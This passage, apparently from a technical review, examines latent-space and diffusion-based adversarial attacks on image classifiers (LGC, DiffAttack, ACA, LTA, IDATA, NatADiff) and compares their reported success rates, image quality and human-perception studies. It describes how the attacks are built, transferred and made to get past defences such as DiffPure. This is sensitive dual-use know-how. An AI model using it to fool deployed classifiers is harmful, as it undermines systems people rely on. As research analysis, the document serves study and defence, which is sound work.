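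Khine and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if its image met a quality threshold. In targeted tests, the thresholds were an SSIM of at least 0.75 or an LPIPS of at most 0.3. They report a success rate of nearly 100% for LGC and say that methods like CGBA and HopSkipJump fail entirely. HopSkipJump can't fail entirely for every classifier and query budget, since its average SSIM and LPIPS for the ViT in the table meet both thresholds.

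To show the effect of adding the difference to the photograph, they also ran both versions of the attack with G(z) alone. The resulting pictures are blurred, with distorted colours and missing detail. The paper gives no scores for these pictures, so the comparison does not show how much of LGC's speed comes from the anchor and how much from searching in a code.

The sizes of the changes provide some indirect evidence that LGC does not submit G(z) itself. Its average change in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 is 2.4, less than half the reconstruction error of the most accurate autoencoder in the Qwen team's comparison, even after allowing for the slightly larger images in that test. An attack that submitted G(z) would be very unlikely to get this close to an ordinary photograph.

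The autoencoder's training set mattered little. LGC used the same ImageNet-trained autoencoder for Places365, and its untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 again changed images by an average of 2.4, with an SSIM of 0.998. This makes sense if the reconstruction errors largely cancel, because the autoencoder then has to reproduce only the change.

### How strong were the rival attacks?

Reza and colleagues tested CGBA on some of the same networks and found much smaller changes than Khine and colleagues did. The table shows median ℓ2 changes after 10,000 queries.

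| Test | Attack | Reza and colleagues | Khine and colleagues | LGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 2.49 | 3.41 | 1.77 |
| ResNet-50, untargeted | CGBA | 0.86 | 5.32 | 1.77 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | HopSkipJump | 17.68 | 18.18 | 11.16 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | CGBA-H | 9.47 | 50.85 | 11.16 |
| VGG-16, targeted | CGBA-H | 7.79 | 28.74 | 8.79 |
| ViT, untargeted | CGBA | 1.10 | 1.40 | 2.88 |
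| ViT, targeted | CGBA-H | 8.84 | 8.46 | 5.63 |

The two groups report similar results for HopSkipJump, and for the CGBA attacks on the ViT. But on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, the CGBA attacks did four to six times worse in the newer tests, although both groups report the same main settings. Different images or network versions could explain part of this difference, but they would probably have affected HopSkipJump too.

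If the original figures are right, CGBA or CGBA-H needs a smaller ℓ2 change than LGC in every row on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. LGC would still lead in the targeted attack on the ViT. The discrepancy also casts doubt on CGBA's low SSIM scores on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, since a smaller change would normally raise them. Reza and colleagues did not measure SSIM or LPIPS, so their results cannot show how much higher the SSIM scores would be.

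The headline result, a sixfold reduction in the change to the image in targeted attacks on ResNet-50, also depends on which rival LGC is compared with. LGC's average change was 12.8, compared with 77.9 for plain CGBA, which Reza and colleagues had replaced with CGBA-H for targeted attacks. Compared with HopSkipJump, the best rival in the same test, LGC reduced the change by a factor of 1.7.

CGBA's search was also restricted. In both studies, it drew its random steps from the lowest quarter of frequencies in each direction, a space of 3 × 56 × 56 = 9,408 dimensions. LGC's code has 25,088 dimensions, so LGC searched the larger space. Because of the restriction, CGBA's normal estimates add no very fine noise. Any such noise in its images probably remains from the random starting point and fades as the search proceeds. The comparison is therefore between two restricted searches, and it provides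 little evidence about pixel-space attacks that can use every frequency.

### Results on faces

Khine and colleagues also attacked two ResNet-18 classifiers on CelebAMask-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. The first classifier recognised identities and the second labelled faces as male or female. Khine and colleagues used 100 pairs of images for the first and 100 images for the second, and compared LGC with Latent-HSJA, which runs HopSkipJump on StyleGAN2 codes.

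| Test | Queries | Similarity, Latent-HSJA | Similarity, LGC | LPIPS, Latent-HSJA | LPIPS, LGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1,000 | 0.719 | 0.987 | 0.119 | 0.073 |
| Identity | 10,000 | 0.811 | 0.9999 | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Gender | 1,000 | 0.794 | 0.994 | 0.052 | 0.111 |
| Gender | 10,000 | 0.824 | 0.9998 | 0.037 | 0.010 |

LGC has the best score in every comparison except LPIPS in the gender test after 1,000 queries, where Latent-HSJA's score is less than half of LGC's (lower is better). Latent-HSJA starts with a clean generated face, which probably helps it early on.

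The Latent-HSJA figures are identical to the ones Na and colleagues published, so Khine and colleagues seem to have copied them rather than run the attack again. The two sets of similarity scores may not measure the same thing. Na and colleagues took theirs from CurricularFace, a face-recognition network. Khine and colleagues describe theirs as structural similarity, but their numbers don't look like SSIM. In their ImageNet results, an LPIPS of about 0.11 goes with an SSIM of about 0.94, while in this comparison a similar LPIPS goes with a similarity of 0.994.

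They attribute Latent-HSJA's plateau near 0.82 to reconstruction error, but its scores are measured against the decoded copy of the source, which excludes that error. The plateau must therefore have another cause. Latent-HSJA would probably score even lower against the original photograph, which would widen LGC's lead.

### The choice of autoencoder

Khine and colleagues repeated the attack on the ViT with an autoencoder modelled on ResNet-50. Its code has 2,048 × 7 × 7 = 100,352 numbers, four times as many as the VGG-16 version. Twice that is 200,704, which is more than the 150,528 values in the image, so the 2k bound doesn't rule anything out for this autoencoder.

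| Targeted attack on the ViT, 10,000 queries | Average ℓ2 | Median ℓ2 | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGC, VGG-16 autoencoder | 6.3 | 5.6 | 0.988 |
| LGC, ResNet-50 autoencoder | 10.9 | 6.2 | 0.952 |
| LGC-H, VGG-16 autoencoder | 11.0 | 8.5 | 0.973 |
| LGC-H, ResNet-50 autoencoder | 10.7 | 9.1 | 0.976 |

The larger code did not help LGC. Its medians for the two versions are close, so most of the gap between its averages comes from a minority of images on which the ResNet-50 version did badly. With LGC-H, the ResNet-50 version did slightly better on average ℓ2 change and SSIM, which contradicts Khine and colleagues' statement that the VGG-16 version consistently does better.

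They suggest that VGG-16's simple chain of layers makes the effects of steps in its code more predictable, whereas ResNet-50's shortcuts between layers mix features of different sizes. A simpler explanation is that a code with four times as many numbers needs about four times as many queries to estimate the normal equally accurately. The two autoencoders may also have been trained differently, since Horizon2333 lists ImageNet weights for VGG-16 but not for ResNet-50.

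### An adversarially trained transformer

The last target was an adversarially trained ViT. In targeted attacks, LGC's images had an average SSIM of 0.941 after 10,000 queries. Khine and colleagues contrast this with 0.378 for Sign-OPT, 0.394 for HopSkipJump and 0.560 for CGBA, but the best competing method in their table is CGBA-H, with 0.763. LGC's average ℓ2 change was 17.1, compared with 24.6 for CGBA-H, but the medians were closer, at 11.2 and 13.0.

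In the untargeted test, CGBA-H had the smallest average change (2.8, compared with 3.3 for LGC), while LGC again had the higher SSIM (0.996, compared with 0.968). LGC's median untargeted change was 2.1 times CGBA's on the ordinary ViT but only 1.2 times CGBA's on the adversarially trained one. This weakly supports the earlier argument that adversarial training makes a confined search less of a disadvantage. The support is weak because CGBA's search was also confined and either attack may not have found the smallest change available to it.

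## Attacks through diffusion models and their autoencoders

An attacker with a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion can encode a photograph with the model's autoencoder, change the latent code, and decode the result. The attacker can also add noise to the code, change the noisy version, and use the diffusion model to remove the noise before decoding. Denoising tends to make the picture look more natural, but it adds error beyond the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

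### Autoencoder error and drift

DDIM, a method of running a diffusion model without any randomness, removes noise one step at a time:

zₜ₋₁ = aₜzₜ + bₜN(zₜ, t)

Here zₜ is the latent at noise level t, N is the network's prediction of the noise in it, and aₜ and bₜ are fixed numbers. DDIM inversion starts from the clean code z₀ = E(x₀) and runs the steps the other way. Rearranging the formula gives

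zₜ = (zₜ₋₁ − bₜN(zₜ, t)) / aₜ

This cannot be used directly, because the unknown zₜ appears on both sides. DDIM inversion therefore uses N(zₜ₋₁, t) instead of N(zₜ, t). As *DIA* (2025) sets out, this assumes that the two predictions are about equal. The error in one step is

(bₜ/aₜ) · [N(zₜ, t) − N(zₜ₋₁, t)]

These errors can accumulate over the steps, causing a difference, or drift, between z₀ and the code z_r that the model produces when it removes the noise again.

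Text prompts can add to the drift. To follow a prompt closely, a diffusion model predicts the noise with and without the prompt and scales the difference by a guidance weight w:

N(no prompt) + w · [N(prompt) − N(no prompt)]

Attacks often use a different w for inversion and for denoising. The two runs then rely on different predictions, so denoising would not recover z₀ even if the inversion were perfect.

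If z_a is the code after the attack and denoising, the total change to the photograph has three parts:

G(z_a) − x₀ = [G(z₀) − x₀] + [G(z_r) − G(z₀)] + [G(z_a) − G(z_r)]

The first bracket is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, the second is the effect of drift, and the third is the change the attack makes. A better diffusion inversion reduces only the second.

### DiffAttack and ACA

Jianqi Chen, Hao Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, introduced DiffAttack. It works as follows:

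1. Encode the photograph and invert 5 of the sampler's 20 steps, which gives a partly noised latent.
2. Adjust the model's "no prompt" input until denoising reproduces the photograph well. This compensates for some of the drift.
3. Denoise the latent, decode it and give the picture to a surrogate classifier. Use the gradient to change the latent, and repeat 30 times.
4. Denoise and decode the final latent.

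The search minimises the sum of three losses. The first is low when the surrogate gives the correct label a low probability. The second uses the diffusion model's cross-attention, which links parts of the picture to words in the prompt. This loss is low when the attention for the object's name is spread evenly over the picture, which is meant to stop the diffusion model from recognising the object too. The third keeps the relations between parts of the picture close to those in an unattacked copy.

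With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack reduced the average accuracy of ten other classifiers from about 89% to 39.2%. The best of five pixel-space attacks reduced it to 40.9%, but its images had a much worse FID, at 79.8 compared with 62.6 for DiffAttack and 57.8 for the original photographs. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the best pixel-space attack transferred better than DiffAttack, reducing accuracy to 58.4% compared with 65.4%. As attacks with a confined search usually do, DiffAttack also left the surrogates with some accuracy (3.7% for ResNet-50 and 13.9% for Inception-v3), while the pixel-space attacks reduced it to almost zero.

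DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then denoises it, restored 13.9 percentage points of accuracy against DiffAttack, compared with 21.5 to 55.5 points against the five pixel-space attacks. DiffAttack's changes have already been through a similar process, which removes much of the fine-grained noise, so less is left for DiffPure to remove.

ACA, which a different group published in 2023, also inverts a photograph, changes the latent and denoises it. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe its search as projected gradient descent on Stable Diffusion latents. ACA alters pictures much more than DiffAttack does. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Yuhang Chen, Chih-Hong Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured an average PSNR of 17.96 dB for ACA and 22.51 dB for DiffAttack, or typical errors of 32 and 19 steps out of 255. In their examples, ACA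 added a second aircraft to one scene and redrew the surroundings of a van and a tank in others.

These larger changes transfer better to other classifiers. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on eight classifiers using images made to fool a different model, a large vision transformer. ACA's images fooled the eight classifiers 50% of the time on average, and DiffAttack's did so 21% of the time. Some of ACA's successes may be pictures in which the original object is no longer clear.

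### Why more steps give more freedom and cost more

Inverting more of Stable Diffusion's denoising steps lets a latent change of a given size alter the picture more. The number of dimensions to search stays the same, because the latent has the same dimensions at every noise level. Early denoising steps settle the layout and later ones fill in detail, so changing a noisier latent can alter whole objects, while changing one near the end of denoising alters mostly texture.

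Denoising does not extend the range of possible images either, because the final image is still G(z_a), which a direct search over the autoencoder's codes could in principle reach. The diffusion model makes some codes easier to reach and steers the search away from others.

Jianqi Chen and colleagues got an FID of 97.9 when they inverted 10 of the 20 steps in one version of DiffAttack, and 66.7 when they inverted 5. Adding the loss that preserves structure lowered the 5-step FID to 63.5, and the adjustment for a better starting reconstruction lowered it further to 62.3. This small final drop suggests that drift did little harm over 5 steps, although FID can miss changes to individual photographs. *SCA* (2024), which describes another diffusion-based attack, reports that small latent changes can alter the final image significantly.

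Memory also limits these attacks. Finding the gradient with respect to a noisy latent means working backwards through every denoising step. This normally requires storing the network's intermediate values from each step, so memory use grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. *SCA* reports that computing its gradients directly exhausted the available memory.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, point out that searching through a long denoising chain may also fool the diffusion model as well as the classifier, so that the picture no longer shows what the prompt asked for. Approximating the gradient partly avoids this, but the direction that helps at one noise level may not help at the next. Their method takes up to four large denoising steps from each noisy latent to get a rough preview of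 the final image, and uses the gradient from that preview.

### Searching the autoencoder's code directly

*Latent Transfer Attack* (LTA), by Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, leaves out the diffusion process and therefore has no drift. Zheng had already searched the latent code of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder in 2023. LTA aims to fool classifiers that the attacker cannot access.

LTA starts at z = E(x) and takes 150 gradient steps to minimise

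−(average of L(T(G(z)), y)) + λ · (1/n) · Σ max(|G(z)ᵢ − xᵢ| − ε, 0)

The average is over random transformations T of the decoded picture, four of which LTA draws at every step. Each one resizes the picture to a random size between 224 and 288 pixels, using a random resizing method, and crops it near the centre. Stable Diffusion's decoder produces a 256×256 picture in this setup, but most classifiers take 224×224 inputs, so a change that survived only one way of resizing would be fragile.

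The second term is the soft pixel penalty, with budget ε = 16/255 and weight λ = 10. This penalty is weak. If every pixel value exceeded the budget by 10/255, the penalty would be 0.39, and halving the probability of the correct label would more than offset it by raising the classification loss by 0.69. In practice, budgets from 4/255 to 32/255 all gave average success rates between 89.5% and 89.9%.

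Every tenth step, LTA also smooths the change to the code, z − E(x), by averaging each cell of the grid with its neighbours, using weights from a 3×3 bell curve with a standard deviation of half a cell. This leaves a uniform change as it was but shrinks a chequerboard pattern to about a third of its strength. Since one cell corresponds to 8×8 pixels, the smoothing acts on patterns much coarser than pixel noise. The last smoothing comes at step 150, just before the final decoding, so the search cannot recover any effect it removes.

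### Transfer to other classifiers

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA had an average success rate of 89.9% across nine classifiers. This includes ResNet-50 itself, on which LTA always succeeded, and the average across the other eight was 88.7%. The table compares LTA with DiffAttack and with P2FA, the pixel-space attack with the next-best average.

| Target classifier | LTA | P2FA | DiffAttack |
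|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 96.3% | 98.8% | 51.0% |
| VGG-16 | 92.8% | 98.2% | 50.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 91.4% | 97.8% | 51.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 82.9% | 83.1% | 47.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 71.3% | 39.4% | 29.4% |
| PiT-B | 91.1% | 65.5% | 43.7% |
| Visformer-S | 92.1% | 85.1% | 46.6% |
| Swin-T | 91.4% | 82.5% | 47.7% |

P2FA was better on the four convolutional networks, and LTA on the four transformers. Shaar and colleagues attribute this to smooth changes that affect features common to both kinds of network. The size of the changes probably matters too. LTA's average PSNR corresponds to a typical change of about 20 of the 255 steps, compared with 11.5 for P2FA. LTA did best with VGG-16 as the surrogate, averaging 98.4%, but its typical change rose to about 29 steps. The researchers credit VGG-16's simpler features for this result, though the larger changes could account for some of it.

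LTA also held up well against defences. Its images made against ResNet-50 succeeded 70.8% of the time on average across five defences, compared with 47.9% for the best competing attack. Three of the defences try to clean the image first, which is harder when the change is smooth and follows the picture's content.

To measure that smoothness, Shaar and colleagues computed the Fourier spectrum of G(z) − x for 100 images. LTA's energy was more concentrated at low frequencies than that of any other attack in the comparison, and it fell more steeply towards high frequencies. However, G(z) − x includes the autoencoder's reconstruction error as well as the attack's change, and the default attack includes the smoothing step. The spectrum therefore does not show how much of the smoothness comes from the decoder.

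### Artifacts from the latent search

Shaar and colleagues also tested LTA's components separately, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Version | Average success | PSNR | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent search alone | 96.8% | 19.87 dB | 0.369 | 122.1 |
| With pixel penalty | 96.5% | 20.24 dB | 0.363 | 119.9 |
| With random transformations | 98.1% | 19.31 dB | 0.387 | 129.9 |
| With smoothing | 82.0% | 22.98 dB | 0.204 | 85.0 |
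| With all three (LTA) | 89.9% | 22.26 dB | 0.235 | 96.9 |

The search on its own fools classifiers very reliably but damages the pictures. Its squared error is about four times that of the autoencoder's unattacked copies, so reconstruction error accounts for only about a quarter of the total. Its FID is also slightly worse than P2FA's 121.1, the worst of the six pixel-space attacks. Pictures decoded from latent codes can therefore still have artifacts. As with GANs, the search can reach codes that were rare in the decoder's training.

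Smoothing removes many of these artifacts but makes the attack less successful. Widening the smoothing in the full attack from 0.3 to 1.2 cells improved LPIPS and FID but reduced the success rate from 97.8% to 82.3%. Some of the artifacts evidently also help fool the classifiers.

The researchers call the random transformations the main driver of transfer, but the table supports this mainly for the smoothed attack. The transformations raise success by 8.3 points with smoothing (from 82.0% to 90.3%), but by only 1.3 points without it.

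In the same tests, DiffAttack's pictures were closer to the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.124 and an FID of 49.0, but its average success rate was only 51.1%. It was also slower, taking 68 seconds per image against 38 for LTA. Its denoising steps pull an altered latent back towards codes that decode to natural pictures, which may undo some of the attack.

### Exact inversion with IDATA

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, changed the denoising process so that every step has an exact inverse. IDATA keeps two copies of the latent, zˣ and zʸ, and uses each copy to predict the noise in the other:

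uˣ = aₜzₜˣ + bₜN(zₜʸ, t)

uʸ = aₜzₜʸ + bₜN(uˣ, t)

IDATA then mixes uˣ and uʸ slightly to keep the two copies from drifting apart. To reverse the step, it first undoes the mixing with simple arithmetic, which recovers uˣ and uʸ. It then computes N(uˣ, t), solves the second equation for zₜʸ, and uses zₜʸ to solve the first for zₜˣ. Unlike ordinary DDIM inversion, IDATA never has to approximate the network's input. An earlier image-editing method, EDICT, introduced this design to avoid drift.

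IDATA uses it mainly to save memory. During backpropagation, IDATA can recompute each earlier latent from the later one instead of storing them all. This reduced peak memory from 37.9 GB to 13.1 GB in the researchers' test. Because the memory for storing steps no longer grows with the number of steps, IDATA can invert 20 of 50 steps.

IDATA also restricts its changes to low frequencies. A Haar wavelet transform splits the latent into averages over 2×2 cells and the details those averages leave out. The attack changes only the averages, which make up a quarter of the numbers. For a 224×224 image, there are 784 averages per copy, each covering 16×16 pixels. The decoded change can still contain fine detail, because the denoising network and the decoder can both introduce higher frequencies.

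| Version | Average success | LPIPS | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 67.1% | 0.162 | 37.9 GB |
| Low-frequency restriction | 64.4% | 0.143 | 37.9 GB |
| Invertible steps | 67.3% | 0.159 | 13.1 GB |
| Both (IDATA) | 65.0% | 0.138 | 13.1 GB |

The low-frequency restriction improves the image but lowers the success rate in both comparisons, although Pan and colleagues say it improves transfer. The full attack is modestly better than DiffAttack. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled the other classifiers 62.7% of the time, compared with 60.9% for DiffAttack, and its LPIPS was 0.133 compared with 0.137. Even when memory is no longer a problem, inverting more steps still degrades the image. Inverting 24 steps pushed LPIPS above the researchers' limit of 0.14, while inverting fewer than 20 reduced transfer.

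Invertible steps remove drift only if inversion and denoising use the same noise predictions. IDATA sets the guidance weight to 0 for inversion and 1 for denoising, so its reconstruction probably still drifts somewhat. This drift may help explain why the invertible steps barely changed LPIPS. It does not affect the memory saving, which depends only on reversing the denoising run.

Even without drift, the autoencoder's error would remain. IDATA encodes the photograph at the start and decodes a code at the end, so an exact return to z₀ would produce G(z₀), not x₀. DiffAttack, LTA and IDATA all submit the decoded image itself. Khine and colleagues instead add only the decoded difference, G(z_a) − G(z_r), to the photograph. Doing the same in these attacks would cancel much of both the drift and the autoencoder's error, because z_r already contains the drift.

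### Querying the target during denoising

The attacks above depend on a surrogate classifier that resembles the target. Yuhang Chen and colleagues instead query the target, which must return its class probabilities. They invert the last 5 of 20 steps, as DiffAttack does, and then alternate between changing the latent and denoising it. This gives six latents to change, including the starting one, with up to Q queries for each.

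Latent-ZOsignSGD, the strongest version of the attack without extra guidance, adds small random changes to the latent, decodes the results, and measures how much each change raises the log-probability of the leading wrong class. It estimates the gradient by averaging the random changes, weighted by these increases. It then moves each number in the latent up or down according to the sign of the estimate, keeping it within 0.1 of its value before that round of changes. The attack stops querying at a given latent once the classifier mislabels the decoded picture, but denoising continues and may restore the correct label.

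The next table gives the average accuracy of eleven classifiers on 1,000 photographs. The strongest transfer attack in the comparison is APA-GC, from *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025). It also inverts and denoises a photograph.

| Attack | Queries to the target | Remaining accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.4% | 57.8 |
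| DiffAttack | 0 | 39.4% | 65.4 |
| ACA | 0 | 38.6% | 64.8 |
| APA-GC | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Latent-ZOsignSGD | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| Latent-ZOsignSGD | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |

The new attack has a clearly better FID at both budgets, but with 360 queries it fools fewer classifiers than APA-GC. It also uses information that a transfer attack does not have, so an attacker who cannot query the target, or who sees only its labels, could not run it.

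The attack's effectiveness depends heavily on how it uses its queries. Latent-SimBA, which tests one number at a time, left 70.8% accuracy after the same 720 queries. Changing only the first noisy latent and denoising it completely for every query was also less effective, leaving ResNet-50 with 34.5% accuracy at a limit of 360 queries, compared with 21.8% for the alternating version. It also took about six times as long.

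Inverting more steps again made the attack stronger. Average accuracy on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer fell from 45.8% with one step to 18.3% with nine. Each extra step also added 60 queries, so depth was not the only cause. FID stayed below 61 throughout, so deep inversion can damage images less than it did in DiffAttack's 10-step test, which lacked the adjustment for drift.

The attack can also push the denoising towards the target's second-choice class. With the strongest guidance, accuracy fell to 6.1%, but FID rose to 67.4. A gentler method, which searches for a slightly altered prompt, used 665 queries and left accuracy at 15.4% with an FID of 60.1. Latent-ZOsignSGD worked better when it spent a similar number of queries on the latents alone.

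Despite the low FID, Latent-ZOsignSGD's average PSNR after 720 queries was only 23.28 dB, a typical error of 17 steps out of 255. Most of this error probably comes from reconstruction. Latent-SimBA changes so little that its outputs should be close to unattacked reconstructions, yet its PSNR with 360 queries was only 24.48 dB. Its squared error was about three-quarters of Latent-ZOsignSGD's at the same budget.

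### The comparison with Latent-HSJA

Yuhang Chen and colleagues also adapted Latent-HSJA, a hard-label attack by Na and colleagues, to run on Stable Diffusion's inverted latents instead of StyleGAN2's codes. They used it to attack ResNet-50.

| Attack | Queries | Remaining accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-HSJA | 720 | 39.4% | 66.0 |
| Latent-HSJA | 7,200 | 45.2% | 60.9 |
| Latent-ZOsignSGD | 720 | 10.3% | 59.6 |

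Latent-HSJA starts with an image that the classifier mislabels and keeps the label wrong throughout the search, yet it became less successful with more queries. This is because the search ends very close to the decision boundary, where the rounding of pixel values when the image is saved in 8-bit format is often enough to restore the correct label. This happens more often as the search gets closer to the original photograph.

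The accuracy figures therefore reflect sensitivity to rounding as well as search quality. An attacker could round each candidate before querying it, or stop a little further inside the region where the classifier gives the wrong label, with some loss of image quality. Latent-HSJA also receives only labels, while the competing attack receives probabilities. Latent-HSJA's images still had a higher FID after ten times as many queries.

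### Images with no source photograph

NatADiff, an attack by Collins and colleagues, starts from random noise. Like Song and colleagues' GAN attack, it has no source photograph to reconstruct, so it avoids reconstruction error and drift but cannot alter a particular picture.

NatADiff builds on the idea that classifiers often rely on context. A classifier that associates sharks with open water, for example, may fail to recognise one lying on sand. To make a burger that a classifier labels "banana", the attack guides denoising with a prompt for a burger, a less influential prompt for a banana and a burger, and the gradient of a surrogate classifier towards "banana". It applies random transformations to the picture before computing the gradient, which weakens fine-grained changes that would fool only the surrogate. It also adds noise back at some steps and denoises again, which can correct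 errors from a bad step.

The prompt for both objects was important. An earlier method that used only the classifier's gradient produced images almost identical to those the model would have generated without an attack. Collins and colleagues describe the difference as an ordinary small perturbation. An image generated from scratch can therefore still contain the kind of change that a pixel-space attack makes.

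With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a wrong label similar in meaning to the true one, NatADiff fooled eight other classifiers an average of 64% of the time, compared with 50% for ACA and 42% for DiffAttack. Two of the eight had undergone adversarial training, which gave them little protection.

These success rates are reliable only if the pictures show the intended class. A picture that contains both a burger and a banana has two reasonable labels, and Stable Diffusion sometimes draws the requested object badly. In one set of tests, the earlier gradient-only method fooled eight very different classifiers at nearly the same rate, between 32% and 36%. This could happen if about a third of the generated pictures were hard to classify even without an attack. NatADiff's rates are well above that, but some of its successes may have the same cause. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that artifacts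 inflated its success in targeted attacks on their largest transformer.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, NatADiff's FID was 51.4, lower than the 58.0 of the real photographs in the same table. FID tends to be higher for smaller sets, and the set of real photographs has 1,000 pictures, while the researchers generated 2,000 per test. The lower FID therefore does not mean that NatADiff's pictures look more real than photographs.

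## Whether people find latent-space examples more natural

Researchers often describe images from latent-space attacks as natural, but this can mean that an image looks unedited to someone who has never seen the original, that it closely matches the original, or that it keeps its true label.

Suppose an attacker starts with a photograph of a cat asleep on a red sofa in front of a plain wall.

- Pixel noise at 16/255 keeps the label and leaves every outline in place, but the wall looks grainy. The image matches the original fairly well and still looks edited.
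- A generator turns the sofa green. Nobody would suspect an edit, and the animal is still a cat, but the picture no longer matches the original.
- A generator reshapes the cat's head until the animal is a small dog. The picture looks unedited and matches the original almost everywhere, but its true label has changed, so a classifier that answers "dog" is right.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, include two of these meanings in a formal definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. The most common label that people give must be the same for the photograph x and the altered image x′, and the classifier must give x′ a different one. People also rate how real or modified each image looks, and the ratings must satisfy

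|average rating of x′ − average rating of x| ≤ Δ

where Δ is a small tolerance. The standard here is the collection the photographs came from, so a slightly blurred picture can pass if the real photographs are slightly blurred too. The definition does not require x′ to look like x, so the green sofa would qualify.

### Tests on digits and generated pictures

Zhao and colleagues ran a pilot study with 20 MNIST digits and 13 responses to each question. They attacked every digit twice, once to fool a random forest and once to fool LeNet, the more accurate classifier. People said the digits looked handwritten in 88% of responses for those that fooled the forest and 71% for those that fooled LeNet. Asked which version was closer to the original, they picked the one that fooled the forest 87% of the time. Fooling LeNet took larger changes, which made the digits look less natural and less like the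 originals.

In the same study, people preferred the latent attack's changes to those of the fast gradient sign method 78% of the time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this figure depends heavily on the noise budget. The latent attack also has an advantage on MNIST, because pixel noise is conspicuous on a plain black background.

Song and colleagues made a fairer comparison by matching the attacks' success rates. For two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, they raised PGD's perturbation budget, to 0.31 and 0.2 respectively, until it succeeded about as often as their generated digits. Workers then tried to tell which of two digits was adversarial and which was real, where guessing would be right half the time. For the two classifiers, they were right 92.9% and 87.6% of the time with PGD's digits, and 76.8% and 78.2% of the time with the generated ones.

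The generated digits were therefore harder to spot, though people could still often spot them. PGD needed such large perturbations only because the classifiers had been trained to resist small ones. Against an ordinary network, PGD would need much less noise, and the generated digits might no longer be harder to spot.

In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) describe an attack that changes either StyleGAN's style codes or the random noise that the generator adds at each layer. Unlike most other studies, they also asked people whether unattacked generated pictures looked real. People judged 74.7% of those to be real, compared with 74.3% and 70.8% for two sets of adversarial pictures. About a quarter of the pictures therefore looked fake before any attack, and the attack added at most four percentage points. People's votes on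 the label were correct 99.2% of the time, so the adversarial pictures also kept their true labels.

### Eight people judging photographs

Shaar and colleagues showed eight people ImageNet photographs one at a time, in random order, and asked whether each was original or modified. The pictures included 50 clean photographs and 50 from each of four attacks that used ResNet-50 as the surrogate. GI-FGSM and P2FA attack in pixel space, while *Latent Transfer Attack* (LTA) and DiffAttack attack in latent space.

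| Pictures | Judged original | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 91.5% | – |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 52.2% |
| LTA | 19.0% | 89.9% |
| P2FA | 11.5% | 83.4% |

Searching the latent code was not enough to make the pictures hard to spot. If all eight people judged every picture, each percentage is based on 400 answers, and LTA and GI-FGSM differ by only one answer.

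The attacks were not equally strong, however. DiffAttack and GI-FGSM had almost the same success rate, but people mistook DiffAttack's pictures for originals three times as often as GI-FGSM's. LTA and P2FA were also fairly close in strength, and people again spotted the latent attack's pictures less often, but by a much smaller margin. These pairs suggest that latent attacks look somewhat better than pixel-space attacks of similar strength. The study had eight participants, so this is weak evidence, and Shaar and colleagues present the study only as an indication.

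Participants saw no unattacked decoded copies, so the study cannot separate the autoencoder's errors from the effect of the search. By LPIPS, though, the copies were about as close to the photographs as DiffAttack's pictures were, and LTA's pictures were about twice as far away. This suggests that the search caused most of the visible damage in LTA's pictures.

### A study with 346 people

Fazlija and colleagues ran a much larger study. They recruited participants online and screened them for colour vision, understanding of the task and attention. Each of the 346 people whose answers counted rated 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial images from one attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The images were selected at random, so participants usually could not compare an adversarial image with its original.

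Three of the six attacks change colours. SemAdv, the simplest, shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, while cAdv and Natural Color Fool (NCF) recolour parts of it. The other three, DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP, use diffusion models. AdvPP uses a generative model to keep the result close to the original's content. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

| Attack | Success rate | Average rating, adversarial | Average rating, real | Gap |
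|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| SemAdv | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2, based on how much the average ratings of real photographs varied in their first three experiments. Every attack missed this by a wide margin. The diffusion attacks generally did better than the colour attacks, but SemAdv's crude colour shift got a higher average rating than both ACA and DiffAttack.

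People who saw AdvPP's or ACA's images rated the real photographs lower than other participants did, and took longer, about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. When the adversarial images were harder to recognise, people seem to have become more suspicious of the real ones too. The gap between the ratings of real and adversarial images is therefore a better basis for comparing attacks than the rating of the adversarial images alone, and by this measure ACA does slightly better than SemAdv.

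ACA also shows why studies should test separately whether an image looks unedited and whether it matches the original. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's outputs as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble their sources. Participants did not compare the images with their originals, so this weak resemblance could not lower ACA's ratings. They also rated only how modified an image looked, so the study did not test whether people still saw the original class.

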